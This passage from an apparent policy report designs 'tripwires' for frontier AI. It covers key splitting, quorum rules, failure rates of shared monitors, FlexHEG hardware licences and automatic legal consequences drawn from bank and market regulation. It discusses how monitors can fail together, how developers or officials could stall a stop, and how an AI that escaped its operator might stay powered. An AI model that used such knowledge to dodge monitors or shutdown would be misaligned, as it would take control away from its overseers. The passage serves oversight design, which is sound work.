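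Convenience can also undo the rule. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock codes set to all zeros for years to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### Splitting a key

Physical keys work when both holders are on the same site. Holders in different organisations can use a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which splits a secret number into shares. Enough shares together recover the secret, and any fewer reveal nothing about it.

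Suppose the secret is 7, there are three holders, and any two should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The person who splits the secret picks a random multiplier, here 3, and calculates f(x) = 7 + 3x for each holder:

- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

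The shares lie on a straight line, and the secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Any two points determine the line:

- Holders 1 and 2 see a change of 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 7.
- Holders 1 and 3 see a change of 5 − 10 = −5 in two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step. Going back one step from 10 gives 7.
- Holders 2 and 3 see a change of 3 in one step. Going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

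Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from her share alone, because all eleven possible secrets fit it. A secret of 0 would fit if the multiplier were 10, a secret of 1 would fit if it were 9, and so on. To require three holders instead of two, the method uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year, then combine them. The holders can guard against this by adding a new random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, to their shares. The new shares, 4, 1 and 9, still give 7, but an old share no longer works with a new one. Combining holder 1's old share of 10 with holder 2's new share of 1 gives 8 instead of 7.

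Secret sharing suits a key that unlocks something, such as the decryption key for a model's weights. But recovering the key puts all of it on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can then use the key alone. The person who first split the key also knew it.

A threshold signature lets holders sign without putting the key together. In a toy version, signing a document means multiplying its hash by the secret key and keeping the remainder after dividing by 11. If the key is 7 and the hash is 4, the correct signature is 6, because 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 6. Holder 1 multiplies her share by the hash to get 10 × 4 = 40, which leaves 7, and sends that. Holder 2 sends 2 × 4 = 8. The rule for combining these two holders' results is to double the first and subtract the second, which gives 14 − 8 = 6, the correct signature, without anyone calculating the key. In the toy version, anyone could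 work back from 4 and 6 to the key, but real schemes use operations that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. Holders can also create the shares jointly, so that no one ever knows the whole key.

A simpler approach is to have each party sign with its own key and the reader count the signatures. This takes more space, but it shows who signed, whereas an ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part. Separate signatures are better for an override because it matters who approved it. They are also easier to move to post-quantum cryptography, where threshold methods are less mature.

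### The internet's root key

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has publicly used a key with divided control since 2010. The key is at the top of the system of signatures that lets computers check that a domain name leads to the right address. ICANN uses it about four times a year in a ceremony at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and three of them must bring their credentials before the hardware can sign anything. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to meet to restore it. The staff follow a published script, broadcast the ceremony and admit outside auditors.

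Each ceremony normally produces signatures for about three months. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would expire, and computers that check them would reject the root's records. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony took place several days late, after a locksmith drilled the lock. The delay caused no outage because ICANN signs well ahead of time.

Two months later, the pandemic prevented most of the volunteers from travelling. Several entrusted their keys to ICANN's staff, who held a smaller ceremony and produced nine months' worth of signatures at once. The system kept working, but those volunteers had given their keys to the people they normally check. A tripwire will face similar emergencies, so its rules should specify in advance who may stand in for a missing key holder and for how long.

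### How many monitors should agree

Requiring more signatures makes false trips rarer but real dangers easier to miss. Suppose three monitors watch for the same trigger. When the danger is real, each has a 0.1 chance of staying silent, perhaps because it has broken down or someone has pressured or bribed it. Assume for now that the three fail independently.

If any one of the three monitors can trip it, the tripwire fails only when all three are silent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two of the three must agree, the tripwire fails when at least two are silent. That probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 28 times as high.

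Now suppose there is no danger, and each monitor has a 0.05 chance of raising a false alarm. The any-one rule trips falsely with probability 1 − 0.95³, about 14 percent, and the two-of-three rule with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, about 0.7 percent. If these chances apply to each round of tests, with six or seven rounds a year, the any-one rule would cause about one false trip a year and the two-of-three rule about one every twenty years.

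Industrial plants face the same choice. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants have standardised systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers often use two-of-three voting among the sensors, because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

### When one cause silences every monitor

The figure of 0.001 depends on the monitors failing independently, and they rarely do. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose a shared cause that disables all three monitors accounts for 0.02 of each monitor's 0.1 probability of failure, leaving about 0.08 for failures specific to that monitor.

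- Any one trips: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ ≈ 0.021.
- Two of three: 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³) ≈ 0.038.

| | Any one trips | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a real danger, independent monitors | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Misses a real danger, with a shared cause | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Trips falsely, independent monitors | 14% | 0.7% |

The shared cause makes the any-one rule about twenty times as likely to fail and removes most of that rule's advantage. Adding monitors hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would fail together 2 percent of the time. Halving each monitor's own failures would reduce the any-one rule's failure rate only from 2.05 to 2.01 percent, while halving the shared cause would reduce it to 1.05 percent. Money is therefore better spent on separating the monitors than on improving each one.

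Engineers call the shared part of the failure rate the beta factor. It is 20 percent in this example, and they commonly assume 1 to 10 percent for sensors in industrial plants. The right figure for AI monitors may well be higher. Three monitors might all read data that the developer supplies, run on the same company's cloud, use the same AI model to judge transcripts, or depend on the same funder. False alarms can also have shared causes, such as a faulty test that all three run.

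Monitors can fail together for social as well as technical reasons. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. A man's shirt caught in an escalator and tightened around his throat, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone may press such a button, so if each person's failure to act had been independent of the others', someone almost certainly would have pressed it. Monitors may likewise stay silent because each expects another to act, or because none wants to be the one who stopped a major release.

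A tripwire can reduce this risk by going off automatically, without a vote, when the log contains a result above the threshold. Using different suppliers helps with technical causes. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest putting three secure processors from different manufacturers beside each AI chip. All three would run the same instructions, and if they disagreed, the result shared by two of them would stand. This protects against a backdoor in one manufacturer's processor, but not against a mistake in the instructions they all run.

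### Signatures to stop and permissions that expire

A response can be designed so that the work continues until enough parties sign an order to stop it, or so that the work stops on a fixed date unless enough parties sign a renewal. Even if the quorum is the same in both, delay under the first design helps parties who want the work to continue, while delay under the second helps those who want it to stop.

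When stopping a model requires approval, the developer gains from delay, because the model keeps running while the developer asks for more evidence, disputes the threshold or goes to court. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in which the US government wants to cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Even if the grid power were cut, backup generators might keep the data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

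When permission expires unless renewed, delay helps whoever wants the developer to stop. The developer has to produce its evidence in time, so it gains nothing by stalling. But a rival, a hostile official or an auditor who wants a higher fee can do harm by not signing the renewal.

The length of a permission limits how long work can continue after a danger appears. If a permission lasts 90 days and a danger appears at a random point in that period, the work goes on for another 45 days on average, compared with three and a half days under a weekly permission. But short permissions need frequent renewals, and some will fail by accident. Suppose each of four signers is unavailable for 1 percent of weekly renewals. If all four must sign, about 4 percent of renewals fail, or about two a year. If any three are enough, a renewal fails about once in 32 years.

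Petrie and Aarne point out that renewing chip licences frequently is a burden for data centres that stay disconnected from the internet for security. They suggest a data diode, a device that lets licences in but no data out. They also note that if a licence covers a number of work cycles rather than a period of time, the chip's owner could leave it idle and save the unused cycles for later. Requiring reports of how much the chip is used would help.

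A tripwire can combine the two designs. Permission to use a model would last for a fixed period. Renewal would be routine and need only a modest quorum, as long as every report had arrived and no trigger had reached its threshold. If a trigger did reach its threshold, the response would begin immediately, even if the permission had not expired.

### FlexHEG's multi-signature updates

FlexHEG is the most detailed proposal for quorums in AI hardware. Its guarantee processors would accept new rules only when k of n named parties have signed them. In the 2024 version by Petrie and colleagues, the processor would also block its AI chip if nobody had installed an update for about three months.

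Petrie and Aarne give the procedure as a short program. The processor hashes the proposed update, then checks, for each signature, that the signer is on its list, that it has not already counted that signer, and that the signature matches the hash. It accepts the update once k signatures pass. Without the check for duplicates, one party could get an update accepted alone by signing it k times.

Quorums can differ by type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updating the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. A tripwire could similarly let two parties change a threshold within agreed limits but require three to replace the test.

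An update can also change who may approve later updates, which is useful but dangerous. Three of four parties could remove the fourth, and if the new rule required two out of three, two of them could then remove another. The number of seats should therefore stay fixed, so that any auditor who is removed is always replaced.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adapts the scheme to a treaty between major powers. All the approvers, probably states or groups of states, must sign any new rule. Each set of rules expires after a limited time, such as three months, but a majority of the approvers can extend it if they cannot all agree on a replacement.

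Unanimity protects each state against rules aimed at it, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. In a tripwire for one company, that approver would usually be the developer, which could then veto any tightening, even after a test proved much too easy.

The smaller quorum for extensions is meant to prevent blackmail. If every approver had to sign, any one of them could demand concessions by threatening to refuse, which would lock all the chips. This would be worst if that approver had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because they would keep working while everyone else's stopped. A majority rule reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With three approvers and two needed to extend, any two can still refuse until the third meets their demands.

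Making extensions too easy creates the opposite problem. If every approver signs a stricter set of rules but one of them can still extend the old set alone, that approver could do so secretly and keep some of its data centres on the old rules. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips report which rules they are running, and keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs. A public transparency log would also prevent secret extensions if chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log.

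### Quorums for the cyberattack rule

The cyberattack rule described earlier let the developer and one other party change any of its terms. This barely meets the design goal, because the developer would need only one compliant auditor to weaken the rule and could still veto any attempt to strengthen it. Requiring any three of the four parties to agree fixes both problems. The table applies the same reasoning to the other powers, and its time periods are illustrative.

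| Action | Who must sign | Who can block it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip because the threshold is met or a report is missing | Nobody; the log is enough | Nobody, except by an override | Until reset |
| Trip on suspicion | Any one party | Nobody | 72 hours |
| Extend a stop called on suspicion | Any two | Any three | 14 days, once |
| Override | Any three | Any two | 30 days, then the response resumes |
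| Reset, after an outside test of the new safeguards | Any two besides the developer | Any two besides the developer | The tripwire is ready again at once |
| Change the rule | Any three, with 90 days' notice | Any two | Until the next review |

A stop called on suspicion expires, so that one worried or malicious party cannot halt a release indefinitely without evidence. A stop that follows from a met threshold does not expire, because the developer could otherwise wait it out. The 14-day extension gives an evaluator time to test whether the threshold has been met.

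Stock exchanges use short stops in a similar way. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Nobody has to argue during a crash about whether to pause, and an unnecessary pause does little harm.

An override in this scheme lasts 30 days, after which the response resumes unless three parties sign again. The log records each signer's name and reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone to review them. Otherwise, a regulator who ignored ten warnings would have a cleaner record than one who approved a single override and explained why.

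### False trips, deadlock and abuse

A tripwire that nobody can easily cancel may itself do harm. In June 2026 the US government imposed a stop with no agreed rules. Perez recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its most capable models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, it had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

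The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

The stop may have done some good, since the developer fixed a weakness it had considered minor. But one party decided the trigger, the evidence and the conditions for restarting. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through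 a transparent process set out in statute.

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains when it may start again. Designers should therefore write down a tripwire's reset conditions in advance. Otherwise a developer that has fixed the problem has to guess what will satisfy the people who control the reset.

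Stopping an AI system can also be dangerous. Perez compares AI with a chemical plant, which operators shut down in a set order because cutting the power at once may cause the explosion they wanted to prevent. Pausing a training run is comparatively safe, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue later. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or network defenders rely on is riskier. The first response should usually be to freeze what is new, such as a release or a further training run, and leave existing services running unless they are the source of the danger. A Washington Examiner opinion piece about a bill in Congress expresses the strongest form of this fear in its headline, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The fear is more reasonable for a switch that can turn off everything at once than for one that delays a release.

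Missed stops nevertheless seem to be a bigger problem than needless ones so far. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. That comparison is weak because a database of harms contains few cases in which someone stopped a harmless system, and because few people have had the power to stop one.

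Developers also need a quick way to appeal. An appeal panel should hold none of the four keys and decide within days. If the threshold has been met, the response should continue during the appeal, or developers would appeal just to gain time. The panel could end the stop if it found that the measurement was wrong, for example because the evaluator had tested a different model. It should not be able to end the stop because it considered the threshold too strict, since that would change the rule.

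A rival might try to sabotage a release by tripping the tripwire on suspicion, either directly or by influencing a party that holds a key. Rival developers should not hold keys. The rule can also limit each party to one such stop every three months, with a second signature required for any further stop in that period. A malicious party acting alone could then delay the developer by at most 12 days a year. A three-day stop at the wrong moment might still hurt, but the log would show who called it.

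Rules can also become outdated. A threshold written for the models of 2026 may be pointless by 2028, and the parties may be too divided to replace it. An expiry date forces them to revisit it, but if the tripwire then lapsed, the developer could switch it off by refusing to negotiate. When a rule expires, a cruder and stricter one should instead take effect, such as an outside review before every release. The developer would want to avoid the extra delay and the outsiders the extra work, so both would have a reason to agree before the rule expires.

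FlexHEG has a fallback of this kind, called a baseline ruleset. If a chip's rules expire, the chip switches to permanent limits that still allow some uses, such as any computation on a small cluster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that if the permanent rules had a security flaw, nobody could force users to install a repair.

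The hardest abuse to prevent is a government using the stop for other ends, such as punishing a company for its politics. If the monitor, the auditor and the regulator are all in one country, its government may be able to compel all three and so control all three keys. Placing at least two of the keys with bodies in other countries would make this less likely, although many governments would object to giving foreigners a say over a domestic company.

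No division of keys would have prevented the order of June 2026, because the Commerce Department used export-control powers and needed nobody's signature. Anthropic carried out the stop with its ordinary controls. Only law can limit when a government may order a stop and require it to lift the stop when stated conditions are met.

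## Writing automatic consequences into law

A law can require a stop that officials would rather not order. Most safety statutes instead let a regulator choose whether to act, so the regulator can disable the tripwire by doing nothing. A statutory automatic trigger avoids this because the consequence takes effect when a condition stated in the law is met, without a further decision by an official.

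People call three different things automatic:

- A reporting duty. When the fact occurs, a company must tell somebody about it. Whoever receives the report may then do nothing.
- An official duty. When the fact occurs, a named official must act. The statute reads "must suspend the licence" where an ordinary one would read "may". An official who does nothing breaks the law, but the licence stays valid until she acts or a court orders her to.
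- A self-executing consequence. When the fact occurs, the legal position changes by itself. A driving licence that expires at midnight is an everyday case. Nobody at the licensing office decides anything, and anyone who drives the next morning has no licence.

Only the self-executing consequence fully meets the definition. It still needs enforcement, just as police still have to stop a driver whose licence is no longer valid. But a developer that carries on after its permission expires breaks the law from the first day, even if every official hesitates, and its insurers, customers and cloud providers can pull back without waiting for the regulator. If the law had created only a duty to report or a duty for officials to act, the developer could lawfully carry on while they hesitated.

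### Prompt corrective action

American bank law has the longest record with such provisions. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Most didn't, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which ties how regulators treat a bank to its capital, roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts.

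| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must also impose at least one measure from a list, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
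| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must close the bank within 90 days, with exceptions |

The table uses the simplest ratio. Banks must also meet ratios that weight their assets by risk, and a bad result on any of them can lower a bank's category.

The scheme combines all three kinds of provision. Banks report their capital every quarter, the ban on dividends applies without an order, and officials have a duty to close a failing bank. Congress expected regulators to resist that duty, so it limited the exceptions. Within the 90 days, a regulator may choose an alternative to closure only if it documents why the alternative would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when banks fail, agrees. The alternative lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator and the FDIC both renew it.

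A stricter test applies to a bank that is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category. The regulator must then close it unless the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, has profits or rising earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. For the bank to stay open, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that it is viable and not expected to fail. For many state-chartered banks, the FDIC is the regulator, so both certifications come from the same agency.

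The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the scheme in 2011. Regulators had used it about ten times as often since 2008, but it had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

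GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late signal. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up first, and by the time capital falls the bank may be beyond saving. Regulators had often spotted the problems early and had the discretion to act, but did not act consistently. They told GAO that the scheme still made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital, which is a benefit, though a much smaller one than Congress had wanted.

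Two failures show how a troubled bank can avoid triggering a numerical threshold. In May 2008 a regional official at the thrift regulator let IndyMac, a California lender, count $18 million received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac officially in the top capital category. It failed in July, at a cost to the insurance fund of more than $10 billion. Silicon Valley Bank remained officially well capitalised without such help until the week it collapsed in 2023, because the capital rules excluded most of the losses on its bonds.

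### Circuit breakers

The stock-market pauses at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent involve even less judgement. The exchanges' rules set the levels, a public index measures the fall, and the exchanges stop trading without needing anyone's approval. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent pause took effect on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index never fell far enough to trigger the 13 percent pause. An industry working group later concluded that the pauses had worked as intended, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

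The exchanges needed several attempts to find good levels. The first version, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12 percent. Share prices rose so much that the exchanges raised the limit to 350 points, but even that was only 4.5 percent when the market hit it in October 1997. They then switched to percentages. The cyberattack rule is similarly protected against becoming outdated, because it uses a network that no released model has yet completed.

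In January 2016, China tried stock market circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent move and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. After the pause, traders rushed to sell before the closure, and the market shut early on two of the first four days. The regulator then suspended the scheme. A tripwire with an early warning close to its main threshold could similarly lead a developer to rush out a model before the main threshold applies.

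### Hammer clauses and automatic budget cuts

A statutory "hammer" is a consequence that takes effect if an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency would ever finish its rules on burying hazardous waste, so it set deadlines for the agency to publish treatment standards. From 8 May 1990, no one could bury any listed waste that still had no standard. The agency signed the last large set of standards that day.

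Companies usually gain when a regulator is late, but under this law, delay would have left chemical manufacturers with nowhere to put their waste, so they had a reason to want the rules finished. The rules were rushed, and a federal court struck down parts of the final set in 1992. Congress chose a milder automatic consequence for food labels in 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration did not finish its rules within two years, its own proposals would become final.

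U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would put similar pressure on Congress by stopping such construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, objects that such a ban would slow AI research but also rule out using new computing for other problems. An automatic consequence should affect the people who can end the delay, and as few others as possible.

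Congress has repeatedly weakened automatic penalties it set for itself. A 1985 law set falling limits for the budget deficit, reaching zero by 1991, and required across-the-board spending cuts, called sequestration, if a limit was missed. The law had the head of GAO determine the cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 1986, ruling that an official whom Congress could remove could not exercise executive power. Congress then gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993. In 1990, with the deficit far above the target, Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending.

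Congress tried again in 2011 with a law that would start spending cuts in January 2013 if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they began in March. Congress then raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021. The designers had made the cuts crude and painful so that nobody would let them happen, but this also made almost everyone want to escape them once they began. For the same reason, a tripwire that freezes one release is more likely to stay in force after its first use than one that shuts down a company.

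### What AI laws do without a decision

None of the main AI laws automatically stops a developer because its model has become too dangerous. The three American state laws consist mostly of reporting duties. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (full text in AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

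New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, or 24 in the same emergency. Under the final wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying its own conclusion. Illinois uses the same test in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

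All three states also require large developers to send, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A California developer can set another reasonable schedule on its own, but a New York developer needs the regulator's agreement. New York's version is much safer for a tripwire that depends on regular reports.

Officials have few duties once a report arrives. California's Office of Emergency Services must review it and, from 2027, publish anonymised yearly totals, but it does not have to act on the danger. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main fines, and none of the laws gives the public a right to sue over these violations. One official can therefore prevent that penalty by not bringing a case.

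The fines are also small. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's original law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the amendment also moved the law's start to January 2027. A company counts as a large developer in these states if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, or about $1 million every 18 hours.

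New York and Illinois do have one provision with an automatic consequence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. If the statement lapses, the developer loses the right to operate, and no official has to withdraw it.

The statement's required contents are much less useful, because they cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but not safety. After notice and a hearing, the regulator may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company operates without a statement. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. A legislature could turn this requirement into a tripwire by adding current test results to the statement and raising the penalty.

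The European Union's AI Act comes closer to tying an automatic consequence to a model's likely danger. Once a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, without any decision by the European Commission. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to persuade the Commission, so the presumption stands if the Commission does nothing. The Act doesn't automatically stop the model, though. The Commission may ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it and may fine the developer for refusing, but it doesn't have to do either.

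The strongest proposal in Congress is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill faces long odds.

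The pause works like a statutory hammer, since it continues for as long as the agency does nothing. A regulator captured by industry can't end it by stalling, but one hostile to AI can extend it indefinitely by never finishing the rules. The ban has a vaguer trigger. It covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a court would have to decide how broad that range must be.

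| Law | What follows without anyone's decision | What still needs a decision | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A duty to report incidents within 15 days | Any fine | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | A duty to report within 72 hours; no right to operate without a disclosure statement | Any fine | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over the statement |
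| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | The same two consequences; from 2028, a duty to hire an auditor every year | Any fine | The same as New York |
| AI Act, European Union | Systemic-risk status and its duties above 10²⁵ operations | Exemptions, restrictions and fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | A ban on superintelligence; a pause until rules exist | Approval to deploy; prosecution | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

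Other federal proposals rely more on official judgement. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks or reverse its release.

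Amodei's proposal differs from the aircraft regulation he compares it to in what happens if the regulator does nothing. An airliner may not carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design. Under his proposal, testing is compulsory but the government has only a power to block, so a tested model can go ahead whatever the tests found unless the government acts. Fixing the consequences of test results in advance would provide some of the protection he wants against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

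### Automatability triggers

An automatic provision can also set when a law takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. One of them generally favours more AI regulation and the other less, and they present the idea as a way to ease that disagreement. Regulation would not take effect while compliance was still ruinously expensive for small firms, and companies would have a reason to build tools that automate compliance.

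In their example, a law penalises the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system can identify such models. The system must wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It must also be available to every regulated firm for at most $10,000 per evaluation.

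The 1 percent limit on misses would be very hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than one dangerous model in 100, an evaluator would have to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss. Far fewer than 300 independent examples probably exist, so the Secretary would have to rely on judgement. The sample clause leaves the determination to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", but a Secretary who disliked the law could use that discretion to keep it from ever taking effect.

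O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability might arrive before the tool that makes compliance cheap. To limit the delay, the law could take effect when the tool is ready or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first, with a subsidy to help small firms if the tool is late. Without a final date, an automatability trigger, which waits for the tool, is a poor fit for a tripwire because it delays protection for reasons unrelated to the danger.

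### The case for rules and the case for discretion

The best argument for an automatic consequence is that waiting always looks sensible at the time. A regulator who stops a model is immediately blamed for the lost business, but nobody sees the harm she prevented. Asking for one more test or meeting carries little risk for her. The savings and loan regulators reasoned this way for years. A rule fixed in advance removes the daily choice and protects the developer from an official who would stop one company and spare its rival.

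Thresholds set in advance may also be easier to agree on. IFP makes this argument about automated AI research, where people disagree partly about whether a large acceleration will happen. Someone who doesn't expect one can accept a strict rule for it because she expects the rule never to apply. IFP proposes a mild version, which would encourage companies that cross a threshold to move people and computing power to safety research or to applications.

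Defenders of discretion reply that a rule only moves judgement to whoever defines, measures or certifies the trigger. IndyMac's regulator didn't have to waive prompt corrective action, because it could change the date on a payment. An official who decides whether a model "completed" an attack could similarly keep a rule from triggering, and fewer people will notice her decision than would notice an open waiver.

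Compute thresholds also become outdated as training grows more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold in the three state laws. One bill in Congress would make such a threshold very hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

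Whether a consequence should be automatic depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false trip delays a release by two weeks, an automatic consequence is worth having even when the trigger is imperfect. If the response is to destroy a model or close a company, it is better to require an official to act by a short deadline, with a hearing, because somebody should look at the facts first. Prompt corrective action stops dividends automatically but leaves the decision to close a bank to officials.

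### Drafting against a reluctant official

The law can name a second certifier so that one official cannot stall by never declaring that the threshold has been met. If the regulator has not ruled within a set number of days, the second certifier can rule instead. In the United States, after the 1986 ruling on sequestration, that certifier should not be someone Congress can remove. Private parties can have a role if the legislature has already written the rule. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a law that imposed tobacco inspections on a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them.

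An official duty has little effect unless someone can enforce it in court. Federal courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but they can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires. The law should therefore say "must publish a notice within five days" rather than "must protect the public". The person who sues also needs a personal stake. A duty to publish can help establish that stake, since in 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a statute entitled them to see.

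Waivers should follow the bank model, but the second signature must always come from outside the agency that gave the first. The reasons for a waiver should go in the public log, as for any override, except for details that would help an attacker. If the reasons are not published, they might go unread until a disaster is investigated.

To keep thresholds from becoming outdated, California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is a useful test for any trigger. But it can only recommend that the legislature make changes. A review has more force if a stricter rule takes effect when nobody acts on its findings.

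Developers will argue that an automatic stop denies them a fair hearing. In 1979 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days for refusing a breath test. The suspension took effect before any hearing, but the driver could have one immediately afterwards. A developer that refuses to deliver test results is in a similar position, although a court would weigh the much larger sums at stake.

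### A model clause

The clause below puts the cyberattack rule into law. Its time limits and penalties are illustrative.

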